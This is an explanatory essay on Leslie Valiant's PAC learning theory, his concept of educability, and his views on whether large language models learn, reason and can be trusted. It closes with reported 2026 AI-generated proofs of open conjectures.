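# Leslie Valiant's theory of educability and his view of AI fears

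## What did Valiant show about learning?

Leslie Valiant is a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard University who gave machine learning its standard mathematical definition. In *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), he argues that humans differ from other animals in their educability, a capacity to gain knowledge from experience and instruction and apply it. He bases his judgement of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) on the same body of theory, which he began in the early 1980s by asking what it means to learn.

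Valiant was born in Budapest and brought up in England. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, took his doctorate at Warwick under Mike Paterson, and has taught at Harvard since 1982. He received the 2010 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Several of his doctoral students became leading learning theorists, including Michael Kearns, Rocco Servedio and Vitaly Feldman, and much of the work described below is theirs.

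### Why learning

Valiant spent about ten years on computational complexity, the study of how many steps a computation needs, before he turned to AI. He told Kearns (2017), in *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Leslie Gabriel Valiant*, that he had looked at the topics of an AI conference of the time, such as planning, search and reasoning, and doubted that all of them could be fundamental. Learning seemed to him to be the fundamental one. In Quanta Magazine's *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life* (2016), he compared the dependability of learning to that of an apple falling to the ground. Children everywhere learn thousands of words, so he reasoned that some quantitative explanation has to exist.

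Statistics already had a theory of inference, but Valiant thought it ignored how much computation learning requires. He told Communications of the ACM that with infinite data and computation there is no real problem, because essentially everything would be learnable. A useful definition had to separate what a learner can do in practice from what it could do with unlimited time. Other theorists doubted that such a definition was possible. Valiant recalled to Kearns that a friendly colleague asked him "Are you serious?" at the conference where he presented the idea.

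### Probably approximately correct

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) treated learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming. The definition that grew out of that paper is called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives its modern form.

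A learner meets objects that each have n features. A correct rule f labels every object yes or no. The learner does not know f, only a class of rules that contains it. It receives labelled examples drawn independently from a probability distribution D, which it also does not know, and must use them to produce its own rule h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a new example from D.

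A class of rules is PAC learnable if a single algorithm can learn every rule in the class under every distribution of examples. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule with error at most ε. The number of examples and computing steps it uses must grow no faster than a polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The error ε allows for rare cases that a learner with limited resources may never see, and the failure probability δ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

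The elimination algorithm, which goes back to the 1984 paper, can learn a hidden rule that is an AND of conditions. For example, objects might have 20 yes/no features, and the rule might be "feature 3 is present and feature 7 is absent". The algorithm starts with all 40 possible conditions, two for each feature (present or absent), and deletes every condition that a positive example contradicts. The first positive example removes exactly 20, one for each feature, and later ones can remove more. The two true conditions always survive because every positive example satisfies them. An unnecessary condition survives only if no positive example in the sample violates it, and a condition that positive examples rarely violate causes few errors.

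A short argument gives the number of examples. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule fits the whole sample is less than |H| · e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

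An AND can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so with 20 features H contains 3^20 rules, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (21.97 + 4.61) / 0.05, or about 532 examples. Although the features can combine in over a million ways, 532 examples are enough to be 99 per cent certain that the learner's rule errs at most one time in twenty. Doubling the features to 40 raises the number only to 971, and cutting the failure probability from one in a hundred to one in a million raises it to 716. Halving the permitted error rate, by contrast, doubles the number of examples needed.

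The formula holds for any finite class of rules, provided that the learner can find a rule that fits the sample. Servedio notes that it covers even the class of all logical circuits of polynomial size, which can express almost anything a computer does quickly, so a polynomial number of examples would be enough. The difficulty is finding a circuit that fits them. Elimination takes about 21,000 elementary checks for the ANDs, but the obvious method for circuits is to try them one by one, and the number of circuits is exponential. Valiant drew attention to this difference by insisting on counting steps.

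### The model of 1984

The model in the 1984 paper differs from what is now called PAC learning. Valiant's original learner receives only positive examples, which he preferred because one can describe what elephants are typically like without having to say what a typical non-elephant is. The learner may also ask an oracle, such as a human expert, whether a given object satisfies the rule. The rule it outputs may miss a small fraction of the positive cases but must never accept a negative one. A single parameter serves as both ε and δ, and an example may leave some features undetermined. Valiant mentioned two-sided errors and separate parameters as variants, and the field later built on those.

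The question of which classes are learnable in this older sense remained open for four decades. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues answered it for finite domains, including the yes/no features that Valiant used, in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026). They showed that a class is learnable if and only if a short series of questions to the oracle can certify every set of positive examples that some rule in the class could have produced. Each set may need a different series, each question may depend on the earlier answers, and "short" means polynomial in the number of features. The answers certify a set if every rule in the class that is consistent with them labels every example in the set positive.

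The original model is therefore strictly more demanding than PAC learning and strictly more permissive than learning from positive examples with no oracle. A simple class that separates it from PAC learning contains the rule "everything is positive" and, for each object, the rule "everything except this object". A PAC learner can learn this class easily because it may overlook a rare exception. Valiant's learner may not, and polynomially many questions are too few to find an exception hidden among 2^n objects. The oracle does help with half-spaces, the rules that cut ordinary space in two with a flat boundary. In two or more dimensions, no algorithm can learn them from positive examples alone, but Hanneke and colleagues give one that learns them with the oracle.

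Their theorem covers the number of examples and questions but not computing time, so it settles only the part of Valiant's problem that he thought less important. Still, the old model has a new use, because systems that generate text train on valid text, and there is no natural distribution of invalid text to contrast with it.

### Induction, and knowledge without theory

David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed. Valiant told the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2024 interview that computer science has solved this problem, in the sense of giving it one clear meaning under which it has an answer. The 532 examples illustrate that answer. They support a definite statement about how often the learned rule will fail, and they require only resources that a real learner could have. They don't make the rule certain or guarantee that it will be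 right in any particular future case.

The answer depends on two assumptions. The first is that future examples come from the same source as past ones. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat on the savannah and may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest. The second is that the world contains a regularity that the learner can find. Hume doubted exactly such assumptions, and no theorem of learning theory removes his doubt. Valiant's solution is conditional. If the world is stable and regular in these ways, induction works, and one can calculate how well. Valiant granted this to Carroll, adding that philosophers sometimes use the word "induction" more broadly.

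Valiant uses this to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. In the opening chapter of his 2013 book *Probably Approximately Correct*, published separately as *An unexpected human talent that computers will soon understand*, he calls knowledge "theoryful" where a good predictive theory exists and "theoryless" where none does. An astronomer computing an orbit from Newton's laws uses theoryful knowledge, as does a card player working out the odds of an opponent's hand. Choosing a partner, doing well in a job interview and speaking fluently are theoryless. People produce flowing sentences, for example, without being able to state the rules by which they do it. The classification depends on who is making the decision, so mechanics is theoryless for a fish, which copes with moving water without the theory a physicist would use.

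PAC learning explains how theoryless skills can still be very reliable. A learner can reach high accuracy on a source of examples without any explanation of why the source behaves as it does. Valiant counts ChatGPT's fluent prose as an example.

### Where learning breaks down

Valiant told Carroll that cryptography is the flip side of learning. An eavesdropper who has collected any number of coded messages must still be unable to decode the next one, so designers of codes look for functions that are hard to learn. Valiant had already concluded in his 1984 paper that some easily computed functions are probably unlearnable. In work that first appeared in 1989, Kearns and Valiant extended this limit to much simpler rules.

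Their argument starts from public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt her own messages and so collect as many pairs of coded and plain text as she likes. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption rule. An efficient learner for that rule would let her read other people's messages, so no such learner exists if the system is secure.

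Decryption looks complicated, so this alone would not show that simple rules are hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant therefore moved most of the computation into the input. For RSA, a widely used encryption system that does its arithmetic modulo a large number, they gave the learner the coded message y together with y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on. An eavesdropper could compute these powers herself, so she gains no new information from them. The rest of the decryption only requires multiplying some of these powers together, which a Boolean formula of polynomial size can do. So if breaking RSA is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all such formulas, whatever form its answer takes. Similar assumptions yield the same result for finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states) and for shallow circuits of majority votes, which resemble simplified neural networks.

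These results are conditional and concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that succeeds on every rule in the class, but they don't show how often the rules people care about are easy to learn. When Kearns asked about deep learning, which copes with very complicated functions, Valiant compared it to other areas of computing where the worst case is exponential but practitioners use heuristics that work, without anyone quite understanding when or why.

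Kearns and Valiant also defined a weak learner as one whose rules need only do slightly better than a coin toss, and asked whether weak learning is as powerful as PAC learning. Robert Schapire proved that it is. His method trains one rule on the original examples, a second on a reweighted mixture in which the first is right exactly half the time, and a third on the examples where those two disagree. It then takes a majority vote of the three. If each rule has error β on its own training distribution, the vote has error at most 3β² − 2β³, so an error of 40 per cent falls to at most 35.2 per cent. Repeating the construction on its own output brings the error below 3 per cent after five levels. The weak learner has to beat chance on every distribution because the method repeatedly trains it on new ones.

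Yoav Freund and Schapire later turned the idea into AdaBoost, a practical algorithm that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples its earlier rules got wrong. Valiant told Communications of the ACM that this technique, called boosting, was perhaps the most powerful general learning method then known. Boosting is the clearest example of a practical tool that came from his theory.

Errors in the data also limit learning. In 1985 Valiant introduced a model of malicious errors, in which each example has probability η of being replaced by whatever an adversary chooses. The adversary knows the true rule and the state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for practically any class of interest, η must be below ε/(1 + ε) for the learner to keep its error within ε, no matter how many examples or how much computing time it has. For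 ε = 0.05, the limit is about 4.8 per cent.

The proof uses two rules that the adversary can make indistinguishable. Under one, an object u makes up a fraction ε of the positive examples and an object w never appears among them. Under the other, u and w change places. The adversary always inserts the object that should be missing. Once the share of corrupted examples, η, reaches ε/(1 + ε), u and w appear equally often whichever rule is true. The adversary disguises the negative examples in a similar way. The learner can then only guess which rule is true, and a wrong guess produces an error of ε. Servedio's survey gives a looser limit of 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or about 9 per cent here. Under either limit, the tolerable share of corrupted examples shrinks roughly in proportion to the allowed error.

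Learners that use only positive examples fare far worse. For ANDs over n features, Kearns and Li showed that the rate of malicious errors such learners can tolerate is below ε/(n − 1), which for 20 features and ε = 0.05 is 0.26 per cent, or one example in 380. These learners are fragile because, as in the elimination algorithm, a single false positive example can permanently delete a true condition. Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed that an efficient algorithm can learn ANDs even if chance flips the labels at any fixed rate below one half. The harm in Valiant's model comes from the adversary's freedom to choose the errors, and later work has not found a way round it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on the achievable error in several adversarial models.

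### Ecorithms and evolution

In his 2013 book, Valiant extends the theory from individual learners to life in general. He uses the word "ecorithm" for an algorithm that draws its power from its environment, whether it runs in a computer, a brain or an evolving population. He reasons that whatever an individual knows must have come through learning or evolution, so one theory should cover both.

Valiant brings evolution under the theory by treating an organism as a rule r that turns circumstances into responses. For example, the levels of some proteins might determine whether it makes another. He assumes that each circumstance x has a best response, f(x). Responses are written as +1 or −1, and the performance of r is the average of r(x) · f(x) over the circumstances that the environment supplies. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. In each generation,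 mutation produces a polynomial number of variants of r, and limited experience gives an estimate of each variant's performance. If some variants beat r by more than a small margin, one of them becomes the next r. Otherwise, the next r is chosen from those that perform about as well. A class of functions is evolvable if, from any starting point, this process has a high probability of coming within ε of perfect performance in a polynomial number of generations.

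Evolution in this sense is a restricted kind of PAC learning, because selection responds only to overall performance. A PAC learner can use individual examples to rule out possibilities, as elimination does.

ANDs without negated conditions can evolve under the uniform distribution, in which all combinations of features are equally likely. Mutations that add, drop or swap a single feature are enough, because some series of them always improves performance eventually without lowering it at any step. Diochnos (2021), in *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism*, reports that the swapping method also works when each feature is present independently with some other fixed probability. Parity functions cannot evolve under the uniform distribution. A parity function is true when an odd number of features from some chosen subset are present, and any two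 different parities agree on exactly half of all cases. A variant that has all but one of the features right therefore performs no better than one that has them all wrong, so selection cannot favor it. A PAC learner that sees the individual examples can find the subset by solving linear equations.

Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable in the model exactly when an efficient algorithm can learn it from correlational statistical queries alone. Such a query measures how strongly a candidate rule correlates with the target, and the result is accurate to within a small tolerance. Evolvable classes can be learned this way because selection depends on no other information. For the converse, Feldman showed how to build mutations that carry out the steps of any such algorithm. These constructions are often roundabout, so the theorem is more useful to biologists for showing what evolution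 cannot do than for explaining how it proceeds.

Valiant does not claim to have explained the history of life. He told Kearns that DNA and fossils provide overwhelming evidence for evolution, but that it is an open question whether biology can sufficiently explain how it happened. Scientists in most fields show that they understand a mechanism by simulating it on a computer, and good simulations of evolution were still missing in 2017. Valiant told Quanta Magazine that biology's ecorithms had not yet been identified. He was looking for one that obeys Darwin's constraints and accounts for everything that has evolved on Earth in the time available.

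## What is educability, and does it explain what is special about humans?

Valiant's definition of learning specifies what a learner must achieve. He complains that "intelligence" has never had such a definition. In Remarkable People's *Leslie Valiant*, a podcast interview about his 2024 book, he cited a survey of 24 experts on intelligence who all defined it somewhat differently. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 541*, he called intelligence "a purely statistical notion". Early in the twentieth century, psychologists noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and they called whatever lay behind the correlation "intelligence". Valiant accepts that the resulting tests correlate with many things colleges care about. He thinks many other tests would too, and no one can learn from a correlation what an intelligent person can do.

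Valiant wants to replace the notion of intelligence with the capability that allowed humans to build a civilization. In the abstract of his 2024 lecture for Oxford's HAI Lab, he says this capability must explain what humans have achieved, not merely set them apart. He also requires that its outcomes be specifiable and computationally feasible to reach.

Valiant also requires his model to be robust, an idea he takes from Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer. Small changes to Turing's design don't change what the machine can compute, which suggests that Turing had captured something real. Valiant told Carroll that educability should inspire some of the same confidence, because anyone who tried to write down a similar capability tomorrow would probably arrive at a similar model. Mathematicians have proved such equivalences for Turing machines, but Valiant has so far only argued that they hold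 for educability.

### The three pillars

An educable person or machine can learn from experience, learn from explicit instruction, and chain together knowledge gained in either way and apply it to a particular situation. Each of these abilities has a formal model. The model for learning from experience is PAC learning.

Instruction gives people the results of experience they never had. A student who attends thirty lectures on quantum mechanics can do a great deal with it without repeating any of the experiments. The formal model is Turing's universal machine, which can carry out any program it receives as a description. An educable learner is similarly general, because it can take in an explicit rule or procedure on any subject and use it immediately.

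The third pillar explains how people answer questions for which they have no examples. Hardly anyone has read that Aristotle didn't own a cell phone, but people can work it out from when he lived and when phones first appeared. Valiant's model of this ability is Robust Logic.

The model also requires a Mind's Eye, which holds a small scene of objects and relations while the learner thinks about it, and the free use of symbolic names. A teacher must be able to name any concept and then use that name to explain the next one, just as a mathematics lecturer defines "commutative" before using the word.

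An educable mind can use what it has learned for purposes that nobody foresaw at the time. Rothman (2024), in *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?*, quotes Valiant's example of a machine that has seen a million cases of a disease and may predict its course far better than a doctor who has seen a thousand. Valiant argues that patients go to doctors for something more than prediction, which Rothman takes to be educability. Rothman imagines a doctor who rules out appendicitis, notices a cycling brand on the patient's water bottle, remembers an article about dangerous bike lanes and eventually finds a bruised rib.

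### Reasoning with rules that are sometimes wrong

Classical logic is a poor tool for chaining learned rules, because such rules have exceptions and sometimes conflict. In classical logic, if A implies B and B implies C, then A always implies C, and a single contradiction makes every statement provable. In *Robust logics* (2000), Valiant kept the chaining but settled for conclusions that are correct with high probability. *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (2019) credits Valiant with recognizing, in this influential paper, that learning should be integrated with deduction.

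All reasoning in the system takes place on a scene in the Mind's Eye. The scene contains a few tokens, which stand for objects, and attributes that describe the tokens or relate them to each other. An example from Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, has three people in it. Bob has insulted Joe, and Sue likes Joe:

Bob(x) & Joe(y) & Sue(z) & Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y).

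The reasoner has also learned a rule about revenge, which holds for any x and z:

{there is a y such that Insulted(x, y) & Likes(z, y)} OR {...} OR {...} ≈ Revenges(z, x).

It looks for tokens that fit the left side. Bob, Joe and Sue fit, so it adds Revenges(z, x) to the scene, meaning that Sue will take revenge on Bob. The updated scene may satisfy another rule. Suppose the reasoner has learned separately that people avoid anyone who has taken revenge on them. It adds Avoids(x, z) and concludes that Bob will avoid Sue, even if none of its examples connected insulting one person with avoiding another.

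The sign ≈ means that the two sides agree in nearly all scenes. An ordinary implication from insult to revenge could be true even if most revenge had other causes. But a PAC learner has to get both the positive and the negative cases right, so the left side must cover nearly all the usual causes, which the dots stand for. Any learning algorithm may supply the left side, so it need not be a readable formula. In a 2019 lecture at the University of Oxford, Valiant pictured a mind with tens of thousands of such predictors, perhaps one for every word in the dictionary.

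"All" and "there is" refer only to objects in the Mind's Eye. Valiant remarked in the lecture that when a logician says all men are mortal, nobody has checked the whole universe. Keeping the number of objects small also keeps the computation feasible. With N objects, a relation between two of them allows N² possible facts, and a relation among r of them allows N^r. Psychologists put the capacity of human working memory at about seven items. Seven objects give 49 possible facts for a two-place relation and 343 for a three-place one, whereas a thousand objects would give a million and a billion.

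A scene leaves most attributes unspecified, and Valiant uses this to resolve an old puzzle in AI. People who are told that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion, which classical logic never permits. Valiant points out that a speaker who mentions a bird would usually say if it were a penguin. When a speaker mentions only a bird, the bird therefore usually flies, so the first prediction was a good one for scenes of that kind. Valiant also accepts rules that sometimes contradict each other. Someone may have learned that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not, and then hear of Richard Nixon, who was both. Valiant advises keeping both rules and learning the exception if it matters.

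The guarantee for a chain of rules comes from adding up their errors. If a chain uses ten rules, each wrong on at most 1 per cent of the scenes where the reasoner applies it, the conclusion is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time. This is because the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one rule is wrong, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the rules' individual chances of error, whether or not the errors are independent. The guarantee weakens as chains get longer. For 100 rules with 1 per cent errors, the sum reaches 100 per cent and gives no guarantee. Bringing it back to 10 per cent requires rules that err at most once in a thousand scenes and, by the formula for PAC learning, about ten times as many examples for each rule.

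The argument depends on measuring each rule's error on the scenes where the reasoner applies it, which may differ from the scenes the reasoner learned from. Suppose the first rule in a chain produces only scenes of an unusual type that made up 2 per cent of the second rule's training examples. The second rule could be wrong on half of these scenes and still be 99 per cent accurate in training. A chain of the two would fail about half the time. Valiant therefore assumes that the rules continue to hold for the distribution of scenes as the updating proceeds. It is hard to say whether everyday thinking satisfies this assumption. He admitted in the Oxford lecture that for general facts, such as when Aristotle lived, it isn't even clear what the distribution is.

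Valiant and Loizos Michael tried the method in 2008 on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. Their program learned rules from single sentences and used them to guess missing words. For some of the roughly 260 target words, chaining rules together did much better than learning alone, but for others any difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Valiant concluded that adding reasoning can also add errors, and that it is hard to do better than learning from large amounts of data. The experiment was small, so it gives only modest support to the idea that chaining helps.

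In *Circuits of the Mind* (1994), Valiant had already asked how a brain might do such things. He proposed the neuroidal model, in which simplified neurons with limited connections represent concepts and can memorize and associate them in a few steps.

The educability model leaves several choices, which Valiant calls parameters, to whoever builds an instance of it. He discussed five of them in December 2024. Belief choice is the policy for accepting outside information, and belief verification is how the system checks it. Teaching to reason covers instruction in reasoning itself. The other two are the rules for managing the Mind's Eye and the way the system forms new concepts. No setting is best for every purpose, just as no one combination of memory and speed is best for every computer, and Valiant concludes that no single scale can rank minds.

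### Choosing what to believe

Valiant told Carroll that writing down the model made him see a weakness he had not fully appreciated. The model has no way to check whether a theory supplied by someone else is true. He thinks people are therefore easily taken in by false theories. They can absorb a conspiracy theory as easily as a physics course and reason from it just as fluently, much as they can follow the plot of a film without caring whether it really happened.

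In *Why Education Should Be Humanity's Central Focus*, Valiant traces part of the problem to evolution. Our ancestors faced no deliberate deception from nature about where to find food, warmth or shelter, so they benefited from trusting their senses. The rest of the problem would remain even if people had evolved to be more suspicious, because people who hear a report from the other side of the world cannot go there to investigate, and physics students cannot verify everything in their course.

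People can at least choose whom to believe. Valiant mentions experiments in which psychologists give children information from two people, such as a parent and someone who seems to know more about the subject, and see whom the children trust. The children have preferences, so they are not completely credulous. He also cites psychologists' findings that people prefer theories that agree with what they or their friends already believe. He doesn't think these strategies are very powerful. They test a claim only indirectly, and they fail when a trusted person is wrong or a group of friends shares the same mistake.

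Some researchers think people are much harder to fool. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people check messages against what they already know and look for signs that a source is unreliable, and that most propaganda fails to change minds. Valiant could accept much of this, since he too thinks people prefer what fits their existing beliefs. But this check protects people only as far as those beliefs are true, and someone who grew up with a false doctrine can use it to reject good evidence.

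In *When we say 'smart,' what do we mean?*, Valiant says the only cure is to teach people what propaganda has done over the centuries and make them aware of their own weakness. This is one reason he wants education to be humanity's central concern. Another is that he thinks everyone shares educability, while the beliefs people acquire through it determine how they earn a living and what choices they make. He doesn't argue that more schooling is always better, and Walter Cummins's review of *The Importance of Being Educable* notes that the book cites the high level of education in the Germany that started the Second World War.

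Valiant also thinks education lacks a science to draw on, as medicine draws on biology. Educational researchers test which methods work in the classroom, but they often can't predict whether a method that worked in one school will work in another. Valiant hopes a theory of what happens in the learner would help. So far this is only a proposal for research. When Carroll asked whether educability suggests better ways to teach, Valiant said he didn't know.

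### Are humans the only educable species?

Valiant argues that humans acquired the ability to build civilizations fairly suddenly by evolutionary standards, so the biological change behind it may have been small. He suggests that several older abilities came together. Animals could probably learn from experience hundreds of millions of years ago, and he thinks even the simplest animals can chain together what they have learned. In humans, the ability to learn from instruction expanded greatly and became integrated with the other two.

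Farming and cities are recent, but Valiant knows of no evidence that any mutation has spread through the whole human population in the last tens of thousands of years. He guesses that educability is at least 300,000 years old and may have evolved in a species that preceded ours. In his account, knowledge then accumulated very slowly at first and faster later. This is plausible, but it means that educability cannot by itself explain why civilization began when it did. And if an earlier species was educable, humans are unique in this only among the species alive today.

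Valiant claims that only humans integrate all three pillars of educability, and that they are much better than other animals at learning from instruction. His book describes chimpanzees that escaped from a zoo enclosure after one of them used a fallen tree to get over the wall and the others copied it. He told Remarkable People that the first chimpanzee solved a problem and the rest were good imitators, but that copying is far narrower than learning from a lecture. He conceded to Carroll that apes can watch a complicated demonstration of how to get food out of a tube and then repeat it, so even learning from lengthy, one-time instruction is not completely unique to humans.

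That reply makes the theory more accurate but harder to refute, because finding a single ability in an animal is no longer enough. Someone would have to find an animal that learns a general rule from another animal and combines it with its own experience to deal with a new situation.

A listener to Carroll's interview proposed the honeybee as a candidate for another educable species. A bee that has found food performs a waggle dance to tell other bees the direction and distance, and Dong and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that bees learn part of this skill from other bees. The listener thought this met at least two of Valiant's conditions, learning from experience and learning from others, and left chaining as an open question. Valiant could answer that a bee can use the dance to tell others where the flowers are, but not to name a new concept or explain a rule about flowers. His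 condition about symbolic names excludes the bee more clearly than the three pillars do.

Theories of cultural learning present a different challenge, because they explain what is special about humans in terms of groups. Carroll mentioned the view that humans learn faster than other species because they trust each other more. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success to know-how that populations have accumulated over generations, often without anyone understanding why it works. For example, some Amazonian peoples remove the cyanide from bitter manioc in a long series of steps that they can't explain chemically.

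Valiant answers that culture on this scale requires individuals who can take in explicit theories from others. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since a population can accumulate knowledge only if its members can learn it. But they differ over what needs explaining. If members of many species could learn enough from each other to get culture started, then group size, trust and the accuracy of copying would matter more than a special capability in each mind. The manioc example also complicates Valiant's view of belief choice, because accepting a procedure without checking it, which is how people fall for propaganda, also protects them from being poisoned.

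Cummins objects that the three pillars suit practical problem-solving better than much of what schools teach. A student can learn the theories in Plato's *Republic* from an instructor, but it isn't clear what it would mean to apply them, and no experiment could show that the student's conclusions are right. Valiant could reply that people apply a political theory whenever they use it to judge a government. Cummins's objection to the definition still has some force, because PAC learning and Robust Logic measure success by the accuracy of predictions, and there is often no agreed way to score a conclusion about justice. For such subjects, the model describes how people acquire and combine beliefs but gives no standard of success.

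Cummins also complains that Valiant promises a theory of human uniqueness in the book but ends up describing human vulnerability. This objection is weaker. On Valiant's account, people are vulnerable because they can take in theories they cannot check, and the same ability lets them benefit from experiments they never performed.

Many of these disputes would be easier to settle if educability could be measured. Valiant has proposed an hour-long test, or a semester-long course, that scores only what people learn during it. Earlier knowledge should not help, so the questions would have to be artificial or obscure. Carroll objected that examiners could hardly know whether a candidate had thought about something similar before, and Valiant agreed that this was the difficulty. Psychologists already use a related method called dynamic assessment, in which they teach a person during a test and observe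 the improvement, but they did not design it to measure Valiant's three pillars together.

Valiant said on Remarkable People that nobody had yet studied educability in this way, and no test built on his definition appears to have come out by December 2026. If he is right that no single scale can rank minds, such a test would need several scores. Until one exists, nobody can say how much people differ in educability or whether training improves it, and the claim that other animals lack it remains a conjecture.

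## Are large language models educable, and can their output be trusted?

In 2024 Valiant thought that language models were not educable. He said on Remarkable People that ChatGPT meets one of the three requirements for educability, learning from examples. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and he saw no reason to assume that it offers more than that. According to Rothman, Valiant's 2024 book also argues that even the best AI systems hardly improve after training, however much new information they take in.

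Valiant was just as doubtful about reasoning. In April 2024 he told Carroll that it is very hard to prove that a language model has abilities such as reasoning, and that nobody had done so. He thought a model might have picked up something extra by luck, but probably had not. He said that fluent speech impresses people, but may be easier to produce than they think for a system that has seen a billion examples.

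### Good on average

Valiant also warned Carroll against relying too much on what machines do learn. A PAC guarantee limits the share of errors over many cases but provides very little assurance about any single case.

Suppose a program that reads medical scans is guaranteed to be wrong for at most 1 per cent of patients. Its errors may all fall on the same kind of patient, so in a group that makes up a tenth of all patients, the error rate could be as high as 10 per cent. If one patient in 200 has a certain rare disease, the program could misread every one of their scans and still be wrong for only 0.5 per cent of patients. The guarantee also makes no distinction between missing a tumour and asking for an unnecessary second scan. This is acceptable for an online bookshop because its profit depends on the average recommendation, but a patient needs their own scan to be read correctly. Valiant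 therefore advises great caution in safety-critical uses.

The warning is a reason to measure errors separately for each kind of case, and to check individual answers where a mistake would be serious. It doesn't favor doctors over machines, because human experts can't promise much about a single case either, and regulators approve drugs based on average results.

For language models, even the average guarantee covers only how well the model predicts text, and a sentence that people would be likely to write can still be false. In a May 2026 paper, Valiant accepts that training and testing a model on next-word prediction is principled in the PAC sense, but he finds no comparable basis for trusting what the text says.

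### The three pillars in 2026

Everyday use contradicts Valiant's verdict most obviously on the pillar of learning from instruction. A user can explain an invented card game or an office's filing rules, and a current model will apply them immediately. Whether the model learns from the explanation or from the examples that come with it is harder to tell. Researchers have studied this with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, which models can partly translate after reading a grammar book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025), Seth Aycock and colleagues found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated sentences and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. On that evidence, the models were still relying on the first pillar, learning from examples. But those models dated from 2024,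 and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Valiant also told Remarkable People that language models have no access to yesterday's news. This is no longer a limit, since OpenAI built web search into ChatGPT in October 2024. Assistants now also save notes from one conversation for use in later ones. The underlying network usually stays fixed, so Rothman's point still applies to it. But Valiant defines educability by what a system can do, so if a system reads a rule on Monday, stores it and applies it to an unforeseen problem on Friday, it shouldn't matter where it stored the rule. The harder part is finding the right note when it's needed, as Rothman's imaginary doctor did with the article about bike lanes.

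The best evidence that models can reason comes from mathematics, and it includes proofs of a conjecture Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture is about the permanent of a matrix (a square table of numbers). The permanent resembles the more familiar determinant. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up every product that takes one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) explain in *VP ≠ VNP* that a polynomial-size circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the determinant. Valiant conjectured that no such circuit can compute the permanent.

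Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026 and that OpenAI released another a few hours later. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent of an n × n table must have size at least 2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. A polynomial n^k equals 2^(k · log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial size is enough. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the best known circuits have size about 2^n, far above this minimum.

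Both proofs come with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A few days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. That proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems, but its AI solved fewer than 10 per cent of the problems it was given, as Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More*. In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own informal proofs, and in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow, 2026) he admits that he failed to imagine it finding the proofs within five years.

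Valiant's claim that nobody has shown models to reason is therefore out of date. He had already moved away from it by May 2026. In his paper, he accepts that most language models can now work out whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, and he counts "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as a kind of chaining. He now objects that models do this unreliably and without any guarantee. By his definition, current systems have at least some of each pillar. How well they combine the three is unknown because nobody has built the test of educability he proposed.

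### Where errors remain

The mathematical proofs are trustworthy because a separate program checked them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's proof of it so strange that it seemed like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". The proof has a Lean certificate, so its correctness doesn't depend on whether she can follow it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, as Gasarch (2026) emphasizes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*.

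Mathematics also suits long chains of reasoning because its rules are exact, so errors don't accumulate. Everyday rules are rarely exact, and most everyday questions have no formal version that Lean could check.

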